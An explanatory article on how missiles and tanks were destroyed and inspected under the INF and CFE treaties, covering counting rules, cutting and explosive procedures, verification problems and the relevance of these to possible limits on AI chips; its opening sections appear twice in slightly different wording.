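# How missiles and tanks were destroyed under inspection in the INF and CFE treaties, and what could apply to AI chips

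## What did the INF and CFE treaties require states to give up?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) of 1990 required the members of NATO and of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to cut the number of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, aircraft and helicopters they kept in Europe. Both treaties specified how states had to destroy each kind of weapon and allowed foreign inspectors to observe.

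Both treaties later broke down, but their procedures are still worth knowing, partly because governments may face the same problem with AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. If governments agreed to limit these chips, they would need a way to show each other that a given chip had been destroyed.

### The INF Treaty: down to zero

The INF Treaty grew out of a dispute over the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three nuclear warheads, which the Soviet Union began to deploy in 1977. Its range of 5,000 kilometres covered Western Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, according to the opening narrative of the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. In 1979 NATO decided to put 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and to negotiate with Moscow in the meantime. In November 1981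 President Reagan offered to cancel those deployments if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of the same kind. The trade was lopsided because the Soviet missiles already existed and the American ones had not yet arrived. Soviet negotiators walked out when the American deployments began in 1983, returned in 1985, and agreed in July 1987 to eliminate all such missiles.

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned both countries from keeping any ground-launched missile, ballistic or cruise, with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had to eliminate shorter-range missiles, with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres, within 18 months, and intermediate-range missiles, with ranges above 1,000 kilometres, within three years. After 29 months, neither side could hold more intermediate-range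 missiles than would carry 200 warheads. The treaty listed eight existing types of missile, three American and five Soviet. Both sides also had to eliminate the launchers and listed support equipment and structures. From the day the treaty entered into force, neither could build new missiles of this class or flight-test them.

Even with a limit of zero, the parties had to agree on what counted as one missile, because a missile can be separated into stages or moved in a closed tube. Under Article VII, if a side stored or moved a ballistic missile in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a whole missile. If the missile was not in separate stages, the launch canister of an intermediate-range missile counted as a missile, unless the owner could prove to the other side's satisfaction that there was no missile inside. For a cruise missile, the airframe counted. I think the canister rule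 is the cleverest of these, because it put the burden of proof on the owner.

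## What did the INF and CFE treaties require states to give up?

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of missiles. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) of 1990, the members of NATO and of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, reduced the number of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, aircraft and helicopters they kept in Europe. Both treaties set out how states had to destroy each kind of weapon and allowed foreign inspectors to visit to check.

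Both treaties later broke down, but their procedures are still worth knowing, partly because governments may one day agree to limit AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. They would then need a way to show each other that a given chip was permanently out of use.

### The INF Treaty: down to zero

The INF Treaty originated with the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three nuclear warheads, which the Soviet Union began to deploy in 1977. Its 5,000-kilometre range covered Western Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. NATO responded in 1979 with a plan to deploy 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and to negotiate with Moscow in the meantime. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel those deployments if the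 Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of the same kind. The offer was lopsided because only the Soviet missiles were already in place. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983 when the American deployments began, returned in 1985, and agreed in July 1987 to eliminate all such missiles.

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned both sides from keeping any ground-launched missile, ballistic or cruise, with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side had to eliminate its shorter-range missiles, up to 1,000 kilometres, within 18 months and its intermediate-range missiles, above 1,000 kilometres, within three years. After 29 months, neither could hold more intermediate-range missiles than would carry 200 warheads. The treaty listed eight existing types, three American and five Soviet.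 Each side also had to eliminate the missiles' launchers and listed support equipment and structures. From the day the treaty took effect, neither side could build new missiles of this class or flight-test them.

Even with a limit of zero, the parties had to agree on what counted as one missile, because a missile can be separated into stages and may travel in a closed tube. Under Article VII of the INF treaty, if a side stored or moved a ballistic missile in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a whole missile. If the missile was not in separate stages, the launch canister of an intermediate-range missile counted as a missile, unless the owner could prove to the other side's satisfaction that it held no such missile. For a cruise missile, the airframe counted as the missile.

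The ban applied worldwide, although the Soviet Union had for years wanted to limit it to missiles in Europe. The United States refused because the Soviet missiles were mobile, according to a State Department report to the Senate attached to the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988). The ban did not cover missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, or anything that belonged to Britain or France. Chancellor Kohl promised separately to dismantle West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles once the two superpowers had scrapped theirs.

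Under Article X of the INF Treaty, a missile counted as eliminated once its owner had completed the agreed procedure and notified the other side, which it had to do within 48 hours. The Soviet Union had more missiles to eliminate because it started with more. By May 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had together eliminated 2,692 missiles.

### The CFE Treaty: equal ceilings, unequal cuts

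The CFE Treaty limited conventional forces but let its members keep armies. Twenty-two states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, sixteen from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact. Their stated aim was to remove the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives in Europe. To do this, they set the same limit on each group's heavy weapons between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains.

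The CFE treaty limited five categories of equipment: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles (mostly troop carriers and infantry fighting vehicles), artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Practitioners call these treaty-limited equipment. A ceiling was the most that a group of states, or a single state, could hold in one category. The ceilings below come from Articles IV and VI as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993). The holdings are those that states declared at signature, as given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*.

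| Category | Ceiling for each group | Ceiling for any one state | NATO holdings, 1990 | Warsaw Pact holdings, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

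Article IV of the CFE treaty limits each group of states to 30,000 armoured vehicles, and the preamble gives 60,000 for the two groups together. Some secondary sources give a different number, such as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, which wrongly puts the ceiling at 36,000 per group.

The one-state ceiling was meant to stop any country from holding much more than a third of the weapons in the area. For aircraft the share was 38 per cent, because 5,150 was about the lowest limit the Soviet High Command would accept. The treaty also limited where weapons could be kept. Of each group's 20,000 tanks, no more than 16,500 could be with active units, and the rest had to be kept in fenced storage sites. Nested zones limited forces in the middle of the continent. Each group could have only 7,500 active tanks in Germany, Belgium,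 the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary combined. The zones did not apply to aircraft and helicopters, because they could cross them in minutes.

The CFE Treaty used the word "reduction" for taking a weapon off the count. A state could do this by destroying the weapon, but it could also convert some vehicles to civilian use or put a few weapons on display. As with the missiles, a tank stopped counting once its owner had carried out the procedure and sent the required notification. Each state had a "reduction liability", the number of weapons it had to reduce in each category. This was its declared holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever was greater, minus the maximum it had set for itself within its group's ceiling.

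Equal ceilings therefore required unequal cuts. The Warsaw Pact had declared 33,191 tanks against a ceiling of 20,000, so its members had to give up 13,191, or 40 per cent. NATO had to give up 5,949, about 24 per cent, which was slightly more than the ceiling required because its members had set their own limits a little lower. Neither side had to give up any helicopters, and NATO did not have to give up any aircraft. Across all five categories, the Warsaw Pact had to give up 34,665 weapons and NATO 12,914.

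The phrase "whichever was greater" prevented a government from reducing its obligation by moving equipment after signing the treaty. If it sent a thousand tanks beyond the Urals, they would still count toward the number it had to give up. The rule did not cover equipment moved before signature, and the Soviet Union had already moved some.

States had 40 months to finish, with a quarter of each liability due after 16 months and 60 per cent after 28. By the summer of 1992 most members had ratified the treaty, but Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan were not going to do so in time for a summit in Helsinki that July. Lynn Hansen, the chief American negotiator, decided that everyone should apply the whole treaty provisionally. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Last Crisis* recounts that government lawyers in Washington hated the idea, and that Hansen won after what he called "a bit of a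 screaming match". Provisional application began on 17 July 1992, and the treaty formally entered into force on 9 November. The 40 months ran from the July date, so the cuts were due in November 1995.

### Who inherited the Soviet obligations

The breakup of the Soviet Union complicated the CFE treaty, first in the Baltic states, which wanted Soviet troops out and did not want to join the treaty. In October 1991 the Soviet Union committed to count all its equipment in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as Soviet and to include it in the total it had to reduce. Two months later the Soviet Union dissolved, leaving treaty-limited equipment in eight new states. In January 1992 Russia's representative argued that only Russia needed to ratify and that it would settle the details with its neighbours. The other governments rejected this, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Second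 Crisis*. Russia then asked for two-thirds of the Soviet ground weapons.

The eight agreed on their limits at Tashkent on 15 May 1992. The *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (Federation of American Scientists, 1992) allowed Russia up to 6,400 tanks in the treaty area, Ukraine 4,080 and Belarus 1,800. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia got 220 each, Moldova 210, and Kazakhstan none in the small part of its territory that the treaty covered. The limits total 13,150, and Russia's share is a little under half. The eight also agreed to transfer equipment due for reduction to one another and to share reduction sites, which would save money.

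A conference in Oslo on 5 June 1992 then required the successors' liabilities to add up to at least the Soviet Union's original liability. This protected the total on paper but did less to settle who would make up the difference if one of the eight states fell short. Several of them had trouble meeting their commitments, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting for TLE Among the Successor States* describes the Transcaucasus of those years as chaotic, with civil wars and abandoned equipment.

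The breakup of the Soviet Union caused fewer problems for the INF Treaty because the missiles had already been eliminated. The United States regarded twelve former Soviet republics as successors to the treaty, but only six had sites to inspect, and four of those took an active part.

### Three tests for any destruction regime

An inspector who watches a rival scrap a weapon has to settle whether the weapon is genuine, whether the owner could restore it later, and whether the owner has hidden others.

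A careless observer could mistake a mock-up or a long-gutted weapon for a working one. Both treaties began with an exchange of data, so that inspectors knew what they should be seeing. The INF parties exchanged numbers, locations, technical characteristics and photographs. They also had to bring their intermediate-range missiles from deployment areas to the place of destruction in complete military units, such as a Pershing II battery or an SS-20 regiment, which presumably made it harder to pass off odds and ends as working weapons. Under the CFE Treaty, the weapons a state reduced had to be ones it had declared present in the treaty's area at signature.

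To make weapons permanently unusable for fighting, the CFE negotiators specified which parts a state had to damage and how badly, but let each state choose its own tools. A state could keep the radios and other parts not on the list, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reductions*. A looser standard applied to some weapons that the Soviet Union promised in 1991 to destroy outside the treaty area. The procedures had only to provide "sufficient visible evidence" that these weapons were destroyed or militarily unusable, and states could disagree about what was sufficient. The INF Treaty banned new production, but the CFE Treaty let a state replace a destroyed tank with a new one if it stayed under its ceiling.

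Hidden weapons are the hardest of the three, because careful work at the destruction site cannot rule them out. After the INF deadline, a single banned missile found anywhere was a violation, but the CFE treaty set ceilings, so finding one tank proved nothing until someone had counted all the others. The CFE states declared 201,005 weapons of more than 240 types, and these declarations had to be checked. A state that understated its holdings would have hidden weapons and also reduced the number it had to destroy. An agreement that capped AI chips without banning them would have the same weakness.

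## How was an INF missile destroyed?

The INF Treaty's rules for destruction are in a separate Elimination Protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists provides in full as *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987). The rules had to let inspectors identify each item, and they had to keep the owner from restoring it.

The INF Protocol has a separate procedure for each part of each missile system. The SS-20 alone has five: one each for the missile, its launch canister, its launcher, the vehicle that transported the missile, and the fixed structure that housed the launcher. The owner could choose the tools as long as inspectors could watch the work. Earlier arms control agreements had set one procedure for a whole class of weapons, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988).

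### An SS-20, step by step

Before an SS-20 reached the elimination facility, the Soviet Union could remove and keep its guidance elements and nuclear warhead devices. The reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere, had to be destroyed. At the facility, an American inspector recorded the type and number of items and could look inside the canister if the American side thought it necessary.

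The crew could blow up the missile inside its canister or burn its stages. They then had to burn, crush, flatten or blow up any solid fuel, rocket nozzles and motor cases that remained. They also had to crush or flatten the front section, including the reentry vehicles and the instrument compartment. If the canister was not destroyed with the missile, the crew could blow it up, crush it, flatten it or cut it into two roughly equal pieces.

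Soviet crews used explosives to destroy SS-20 missiles at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a history published by the American inspection agency, describes the destruction of the last two there on 12 May 1991. The crew first crushed the two front sections, then detonated the missiles as inspectors, officers and journalists watched.

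Destroying the launcher, the vehicle that carried the missile and raised it to fire, took more steps. The crew removed the raising and launching mechanism and cut each of its components into two roughly equal pieces. They took off the launch support equipment and cut away the mountings and the levelling supports, which steadied the vehicle, then cut those supports in two. They also cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis behind the rear axle. The crew did almost the same to the transporter vehicle. Afterwards, a Soviet representative and the leader of the American team confirmed the type and number of items in writing.

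### Burning a Pershing and sawing up a cruise missile

The United States had the same choice between explosion and burning for the Pershing II, and it chose burning, by static firing. A crew fixed the stage in a stand, ignited it, let the fuel burn out, and then crushed or flattened what remained. The United States had disposed of most of its earlier missiles this way.

The first firing took place on 8 September 1988 at the Longhorn Army Ammunition Plant in Texas. Crews bolted two stages of the older Pershing IA into test stands and lit the motors while Soviet inspectors, Vice President Bush and almost a hundred journalists watched. One missile was destroyed in about 30 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Destroys 1st Nuclear Missiles*.

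Engineers also use static firings to test rocket motors, so the owner could have collected test data while destroying a stage. To prevent this, the negotiators banned data-collecting instruments from any stage the owner burned. An inspector checked for them beforehand and then kept the stage in sight until it burned out.

The American ground-launched cruise missile, the BGM-109G, is essentially a small pilotless aircraft. Crews had to cut the airframe lengthwise into two pieces, sever the wings and tail, and crush or flatten the front section. The Protocol doesn't explain the lengthwise cut, but the reason is probably that it damages the whole body, whereas a mechanic could rejoin a tube cut across the middle with a sleeve or one ring of welds. The same procedure applied to the Soviet cruise missile, the SSC-X-4. At Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, the Americans also planned to burn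 the sawn pieces, which was not required.

The oldest Soviet missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, had propellant tanks instead of solid-fuel stages. Crews cut off their nozzles and cut the tanks and the instrument compartment in half.

### Why the cuts had to avoid assembly joints

The crew had to make many of the cuts away from assembly joints, the places where the manufacturer designed parts to fit together. If the crew had separated a launcher at its joints, a mechanic could have put it back together with the original fittings, but a cut through solid metal leaves two ends with nothing to fasten them.

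The White House claimed only that this made reassembly "substantially more difficult", which seems about right, since a good workshop can weld steel back together. The requirement for two roughly equal pieces also prevented an owner from trimming a few centimetres off one end of a part and declaring it destroyed.

Crews had to cut American launchers more severely than Soviet ones. They cut the chassis of each Pershing II and cruise missile launcher in half, and the cut could not be at a joint. They cut only the rear end off an SS-20 chassis, and that cut could be at a joint. The White House acknowledged the difference and said the United States had proposed cutting its own launchers in half. Most of the chassis was also left intact on the other Soviet launchers. Crews cut at least 1.10 metres off the SS-12's chassis and at least 0.85 metres off the SS-23's, and they cut the SSC-X-4's at a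 point no more than 0.70 metres behind the rear axle.

The launcher's tail was probably chosen because it held the pivot on which the vehicle raised its missile. A photograph in Harahan's book shows Soviet soldiers at Sarny, in Ukraine, cutting off the rear section of an SS-20 launcher. The caption identifies this section as the trunnion block, and a trunnion is a pivot.

Most of the heavy vehicle remained, since the Protocol did not require crews to damage the engine, cab, wheels or the rest of the frame. The vehicle could not be restored for purposes inconsistent with the treaty, but the Soviet Union could presumably have used it as a truck or as the base for a crane. Harahan's chapter on the eliminations does not record what happened to these vehicles.

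To make a shortened SS-20 launcher usable again, the Soviet Union would have needed a new raising mechanism, new supports and mountings, and a rebuilt rear frame. It would also have had to break the ban on producing launchers. These were real obstacles, but a chassis cut in two, like the Pershing launcher's, was a greater one. An inspector could also see at a glance that half a Pershing launcher was useless, but had to know which part mattered to judge a shortened SS-20 launcher.

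The negotiators did close one related gap by counting the armies' vehicles for teaching launcher drivers, 29 American and 65 Soviet, as training launchers. Crews had to cut a training launcher's chassis in the same place as a real launcher's. They could destroy other training equipment by crushing, flattening, cutting or exploding it, and inspectors could check the results afterwards.

### Where the work was done

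The two countries listed twelve elimination sites when the treaty entered into force. The table follows Harahan's account of them and gives the method in the Protocol where he does not name one.

| Site | Items | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Longhorn, Texas | Pershing IA missiles and some Pershing IIs | Static firing, then crushing |
| Pueblo, Colorado | Other Pershing II missiles and some launchers | Static firing; cutting for launchers |
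| Davis-Monthan, Arizona | Cruise missiles and their launchers | Cutting |
| Hausen, West Germany | Pershing II launchers | Cutting |
| Kapustin Yar | SS-20 missiles | Explosion |
| Chita and Kansk | SS-20 missiles | Launching |
| Saryozek | SS-12 and SS-23 missiles | Explosion |
| Sarny | SS-20 launchers and transporters | Cutting |
| Stan'kovo | SS-12 and SS-23 launchers | Cutting |
| Lesnaya | SS-4 and SS-5 missiles | Cutting |
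| Jelgava | SSC-X-4 missiles and launchers | Cutting |

Article V of the treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) required elimination sites for shorter-range missiles to be at least 1,000 kilometres from those for their launchers. The Soviet Union therefore could not send its SS-12 and SS-23 missiles to the same site as their launchers. Presumably this was to stop either side from gathering usable weapons at a place meant for scrapping them.

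Soviet officials had said they would use up to two tons of dynamite on the nine-ton SS-12s at Saryozek, in Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Begin Destroying Missiles as Inspectors Watch*. The ten American inspectors watched the explosions from a hilltop two miles away. A blast that large leaves little of a missile to restore or examine, so the inspectors depended heavily on what they had seen beforehand.

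A map in Harahan's book appears to mark the Pershing II burns at Pueblo as subject to the weather. That affected the schedule, not the method, and his chapter on the eliminations reports no procedure that either side changed for safety or environmental reasons. The two governments could have made such a change fairly easily. The Protocol allowed them to agree on a different procedure in the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's joint body, without amending the treaty, as long as the new procedure achieved the same result.

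### Launching missiles to destroy them

Under Article X, each side could also eliminate up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them during the treaty's first six months. The treaty banned flight tests, and a launch for destruction looks much like a test from the outside, so the negotiators made these launches as uninformative as they could.

The owner had to fire the missiles one at a time, at least six hours apart, from a declared elimination facility to an impact area it already used for that type. All stages had to ignite. The owner could not transmit or recover data except unencrypted signals for range safety, and could not use the missile as a target for an interceptor. Just before each launch, an inspector looked at the missile to confirm its type.

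The six-hour gap between launches delayed the owner only slightly, since even 100 launches would have taken only about 25 days. It prevented the owner from firing a salvo, which would have been useful practice for war. Launch crews could still get some practice and see whether the missile left the ground properly, but this was less useful to a country that was about to lose the whole class of missiles.

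The Soviet Union destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them from Chita and Kansk, in Siberia, with American inspectors present each time. The United States had the same option but did not use it.

### Museum pieces, accidents and buildings

Each side could also put up to 15 missiles, 15 launch canisters and 15 launchers on static display, including training items. The owner had to remove the propellant and disable the launcher's raising mechanism, then tell the other side where the item would be displayed. The other side had 60 days to inspect it. A photograph in The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* shows Soviet and American missiles at the Smithsonian's Air and Space Museum in Washington.

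Putting a missile on static display was the least destructive way to eliminate it, because nobody had to cut it up. A displayed missile was easier to restore than a crushed one. The main safeguards were that both sides knew where each displayed missile was and that the quota was only 15 missiles, too few to make much of a force.

An accident could also remove an item from the count. If a country lost a missile or destroyed it by accident, it had to report the type, the circumstances and the approximate or assumed location within the usual 48 hours. The other side could then inspect that location. In principle, a country could have hidden a missile by declaring it lost, and an inspection would not have helped much if the reported location was, for example, the bottom of a lake. But repeated losses would have looked suspicious.

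Each side had to destroy its fixed structures in place. These were the buildings that housed SS-20 launchers and the launch pad shelters for the Pershing II. Crews demolished or dismantled the upper structure and removed it, then dug up or blew up the foundation. They had to leave the destroyed foundation visible to the other side's satellites for six months, or until inspectors had visited.

Satellites worked well here because a foundation stays in place. They would have helped much less with missile stages, since a crew could burn a stage at one site and replace it from a warehouse at another.

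### Why both sides kept the warheads

The treaty's main omission was that it did not require either side to dismantle its nuclear warheads. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the treaty had no provisions for counting or verifying warheads either, only for separating them from their missiles. The United States put its warheads and guidance systems into storage. At Saryozek, the Soviet officer in charge of the site told reporters that the nuclear charges would be used only for peaceful purposes, but would not say where.

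The White House gave the Senate several reasons for not requiring the destruction of warheads and guidance elements. One was that destroying them would be meaningless unless the treaty also banned making new ones. This is true, but the treaty did ban making new missiles, so the negotiators could in principle have extended the ban. The more important reason was that such a ban would have been extremely difficult to check because warheads are small. The White House also wanted to keep the fissile material, which it considered necessary for national security.

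I think the second reason justifies the decision on its own, given what inspectors could do in 1987. They could recognise a missile by its size and shape and measure it from the outside. But to confirm that an object was a real warhead, they would have needed much closer access to one of the most secret things either country owned.

The drawback was that the treaty removed a means of delivery but left the explosive available. Either side could have put a stored warhead device in a bomb or a sea-launched missile, if the device could be made to fit, or a stored guidance unit in a missile the treaty allowed. The reentry vehicles, however, had to be eliminated, even those for West Germany's Pershing IAs, which carried American warheads. The United States agreed to bring these reentry vehicles home and eliminate them in the last 15 days of the three-year period.

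The United States later sought to correct this omission. In her foreword to *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024), Rose Gottemoeller writes that the United States had long wanted direct limits on warheads, partly because Russia had more of them for shorter-range weapons. But she says the old obstacle is that the United States must give Russian inspectors the same access at home that American inspectors demand in Russia, and neither the military nor the weapons laboratories will accept inspections that reveal too much about a warhead's design.

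## How was a tank, armoured vehicle or gun destroyed under the CFE Treaty?

The CFE Treaty let states keep more of a weapon than the INF Treaty did. A state could remove the engine and tracks from a tank before destroying it.

The rules are in the treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*. An official commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, gives the negotiators' reasons for many of them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts both, along with other documents from the treaty and a history of its inspections.

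### What counted as a whole tank

A state had to bring each tank to a declared reduction site with its hull, turret and main gun. The gun included the tube, the breech and the trunnions with their mounts. The breech is the rear end, which opens for loading and must close before firing. The trunnions are the pivots on which the gun tilts up and down.

These parts had to arrive as a "complete assembly", which, according to the FAS analysis, meant that all the listed parts had to be present and joined together. A tank without an engine could still qualify. Without this rule, a state could have collected pieces from derelict tanks, presented them as a tank taken apart for transport, and claimed credit for destroying it.

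American inspectors had to apply this rule in October 1992 at Dabrowa Gornicza in Poland, where they found 43 T-55 tanks taken apart and stacked. The team's leader, Lieutenant Colonel Edward Gallagher, recorded an "ambiguity", a formal note of doubt in the inspection report, because his team could not tell whether the parts came from real tanks or a store of spares. The Poles replied that separate parts were easier to transport and broke up better under a wrecking ball. According to FAS, the Americans wrote down the serial numbers, spent three days watching the parts being smashed and confirmed that all 43 tanks had been destroyed. Poland later began presenting its tanks assembled.

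Some weapons arrived with parts missing. In March 1993 Hungary presented 18 T-34 tanks without breech blocks, which close the rear end of the gun barrel. The Hungarians produced papers showing that an ironworks had destroyed 86 such blocks in July 1989, before the treaty existed, and Gallagher accepted the explanation. That November, ten of the 38 OT-62 personnel carriers at Trencin, in Slovakia, had no turrets, although the photographs exchanged under the treaty showed one. The Slovaks said that only one model of the OT-62 had a turret. The Joint Consultative Group, where the treaty's members settled questions about how to carry it out, later added "OT-62, without turret" to the list of equipment.

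American team leaders recorded only four ambiguities in 110 reduction missions, and all four concerned how a state had presented its weapons. The presentation rule protected the count of destroyed weapons, because an inspector could accurately measure the cuts on a pile of scrap and still not know whether it had ever been a tank.

### Cutting up a tank

The Protocol allowed four ways to destroy a tank. Most states chose severing, which meant cutting particular parts of the gun and hull. The crew first removed the equipment that operated the weapons from the chassis, then lifted off the turret.

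The crew then disabled the breech. In a working gun, the breech block sits inside a heavy steel breech ring and seals the tube when the gun fires. The crew could weld the block to the ring in at least two places, which stopped anyone from loading the gun. Or they could cut through one side of the ring along the length of the cavity that holds the block, so that the ring could no longer hold the block safely during firing.

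Next, the crew cut the gun tube in two no more than 100 millimetres from the breech ring. A cut near the muzzle might have left a shorter gun that still worked. Destroying the tube alone would not have been enough for artillery. The FAS analysis notes that some artillery has replaceable tubes, so an army could have fitted a spare to an undamaged breech. The same reasoning presumably applied to tanks.

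The crew also cut off one of the gun's trunnions and the turret mount that held it, so a replacement gun would have had no support on that side.

Two sets of cuts disabled the hull. The first was around the turret opening, the round hole in the roof where the turret sits and turns. The crew cut two sections out of its edge, each covering at least 60 degrees of the circle and reaching at least 200 millimetres outward. This left no complete ring for a replacement turret to turn on.

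The second set removed the final drive openings. The final drive is the last gears between the engine and the wheel that pulls the track, and it passes through an opening low in the side of the hull. The crew cut a piece containing the whole opening out of each side of the hull. New gears would not have made the tank mobile again, because there was nowhere to mount them.

Most of these cuts destroyed the places where replaceable parts attach. Armies keep spare guns and gears, but a turret opening or a trunnion mount is part of the armoured body and much harder to replace. The INF negotiators had a similar aim when they told crews not to cut at assembly joints, though their rule left the joints useless instead of removing them as the CFE cuts did.

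According to the FAS analysis, destruction was meant to remove a tank's firepower, mobility and armour protection. Severing thoroughly removed its firepower and mobility. It did less to the armour, since most of the steel remained in place with large holes in it, but a tank that cannot move or shoot is of little use to an army.

### Blowing up, squeezing and smashing

The other three methods required less precise cutting, or none. The table gives the minimum damage to a tank under the original Protocol.

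| Method | Gun | Hull and turret | Tracks and drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severing | Breech welded or cut, tube cut near the breech ring, one trunnion and its mount cut | Two sections cut from the turret opening | Both final drive openings cut out |
| Explosive demolition | Breech block torn off, fused or deformed; tube split; gun mount ruptured | Both cracked and distorted | At least one road wheel station destroyed |
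| Deformation | Breech and tube as for severing, one trunnion cut | Width of each reduced by at least 20 per cent | No separate requirement |
| Smashing | One trunnion and its mount disabled, breech ring visibly deformed, tube cracked or bent | Hull cracked in at least three places, turret in at least one | No separate requirement |

For explosive demolition, the crew had to place charges inside the gun tube, inside the turret near the gun's mounting, and on the inside and outside of the hull. They left the hatches open to vent the blast and fired all the charges at once. The outside charge had to avoid natural weaknesses such as welds and escape hatches. The Protocol gives no reason, but a blast at a weld might only have opened a seam that a welder could close again.

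Deformation meant pressing the hull and turret until each was a fifth narrower. The crew still had to weld or cut the breech and cut the tube by hand, so the press saved them little work on the gun.

To destroy a tank by smashing, a crew dropped a heavy steel ball on it until the required cracks appeared. They did not have to take off the turret first or make measured cuts. An inspector could count the cracks, but deciding whether a breech ring was "visibly" deformed took some judgment.

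Neither deformation nor smashing required separate damage to the drive, so in theory a crew could have cracked a hull in three places and left the vehicle able to roll. A more general rule covered such cases. Unless the Protocol provided otherwise, a state had to reduce its weapons so as to "preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes". The FAS analysis calls this provision critical, especially where there was doubt about compliance with the detailed procedures.

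### Armoured vehicles, guns and rocket launchers

A plain armoured personnel carrier was simpler to destroy, because its main military use was to move soldiers under armour. A crew had to remove any equipment that operated its weapons and then immobilise the carrier by cutting out both final drive openings if it was tracked, or the mountings of both front gearboxes if it was wheeled. The state could keep machine guns smaller than 20 millimetres and the turrets that held them.

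Crews also had to destroy the weapons on infantry fighting vehicles and other armoured vehicles with heavy guns. They removed the turret and made much the same cuts to the gun and turret opening as on a tank. They could also use explosives or a wrecking ball, but the original Protocol did not allow deformation for these vehicles. Before using explosives, they had to close the hatches, whereas on a tank they had to open them. Closing the hatches trapped the blast, which presumably helped split the thinner sides and roof.

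A towed gun has no hull, so crews cut the gun and its carriage. They disabled the breech, cut the tube within 100 millimetres of the breech ring and cut off the left trunnion with its mounting. They also cut the trails, the long legs that brace the gun against the ground, roughly in half. For a mortar, they could either cut the base plate in half or bend the tube at its middle and fold the plate by at least 45 degrees.

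A self-propelled gun looks a lot like a tank. Crews had to disable its gun and cut out its final drive openings, but they did not have to cut the turret opening. The vehicle stayed somewhat more intact than a severed tank, but it could no longer fire or drive.

Rocket launchers have no breech to weld, so crews removed the launch tubes or rails, their bases and the gears that raised them, and cut them into two roughly equal parts. As under the INF Treaty, they could not cut at assembly joints. Crews could also make the cuts with a shaped explosive charge, or visibly bend the tubes, bases and sighting system near the middle instead of cutting.

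Only the fuselage of an aircraft had to be destroyed, because several states insisted on keeping the wings. A crew cut the fuselage into three parts, with one cut just in front of the cockpit and another through the central wing section, or compressed it by at least 30 per cent in height, width or length. A state could also shoot down up to 200 aircraft as target drones. For a helicopter, the crew either cut off the tail and damaged at least two of the transmission mounts, used explosives to break the fuselage in two through the area of those mounts, or compressed the fuselage by 30 per cent.

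### The methods states chose

States chose their own tools. According to the FAS analysis, a crew could use either TNT or plastic explosive as long as the tank ended up in the required condition. A state could also choose a different method for each weapon. This flexibility suited the treaty's members, which had very different equipment. It also suited inspectors, because they could check most cuts with a tape measure and did not need to approve the cutting tools.

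In practice, most states cut up their weapons with torches. Contractors at Buccino, Italy, destroyed American M-47 tanks this way. Photographs reproduced by FAS show a tank with its tracks already removed, technicians making the cuts, and a Czech team inspecting the severed parts before they went for scrap.

Poland preferred to smash each weapon by placing it on a pad and repeatedly dropping an eight-ton ball on it from a crane. Colonel Stanislaw Malinowski, who ran Poland's verification centre, said an ordinary surface would break after three or four drops, and that Poland had patented the material it used for the pad, as FAS reports.

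Of the Protocol's four methods for destroying tanks, only severing and smashing proved useful on a large scale. States did not use the other two, explosives and deformation, which were more expensive and less efficient. NATO countries tested explosives, hoping to find a cheap method, but got poor results. They could press a tank into the required shape if they first heated the metal until it weakened, but this cost too much.

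### The additional procedures of 1993

Even severing was slow and costly for states with thousands of weapons to destroy. Some of them had expected this during the negotiations, and at their request the Protocol allowed any member to propose a new procedure. The Joint Consultative Group had to approve each proposal, so the other members could reject methods that did too little damage.

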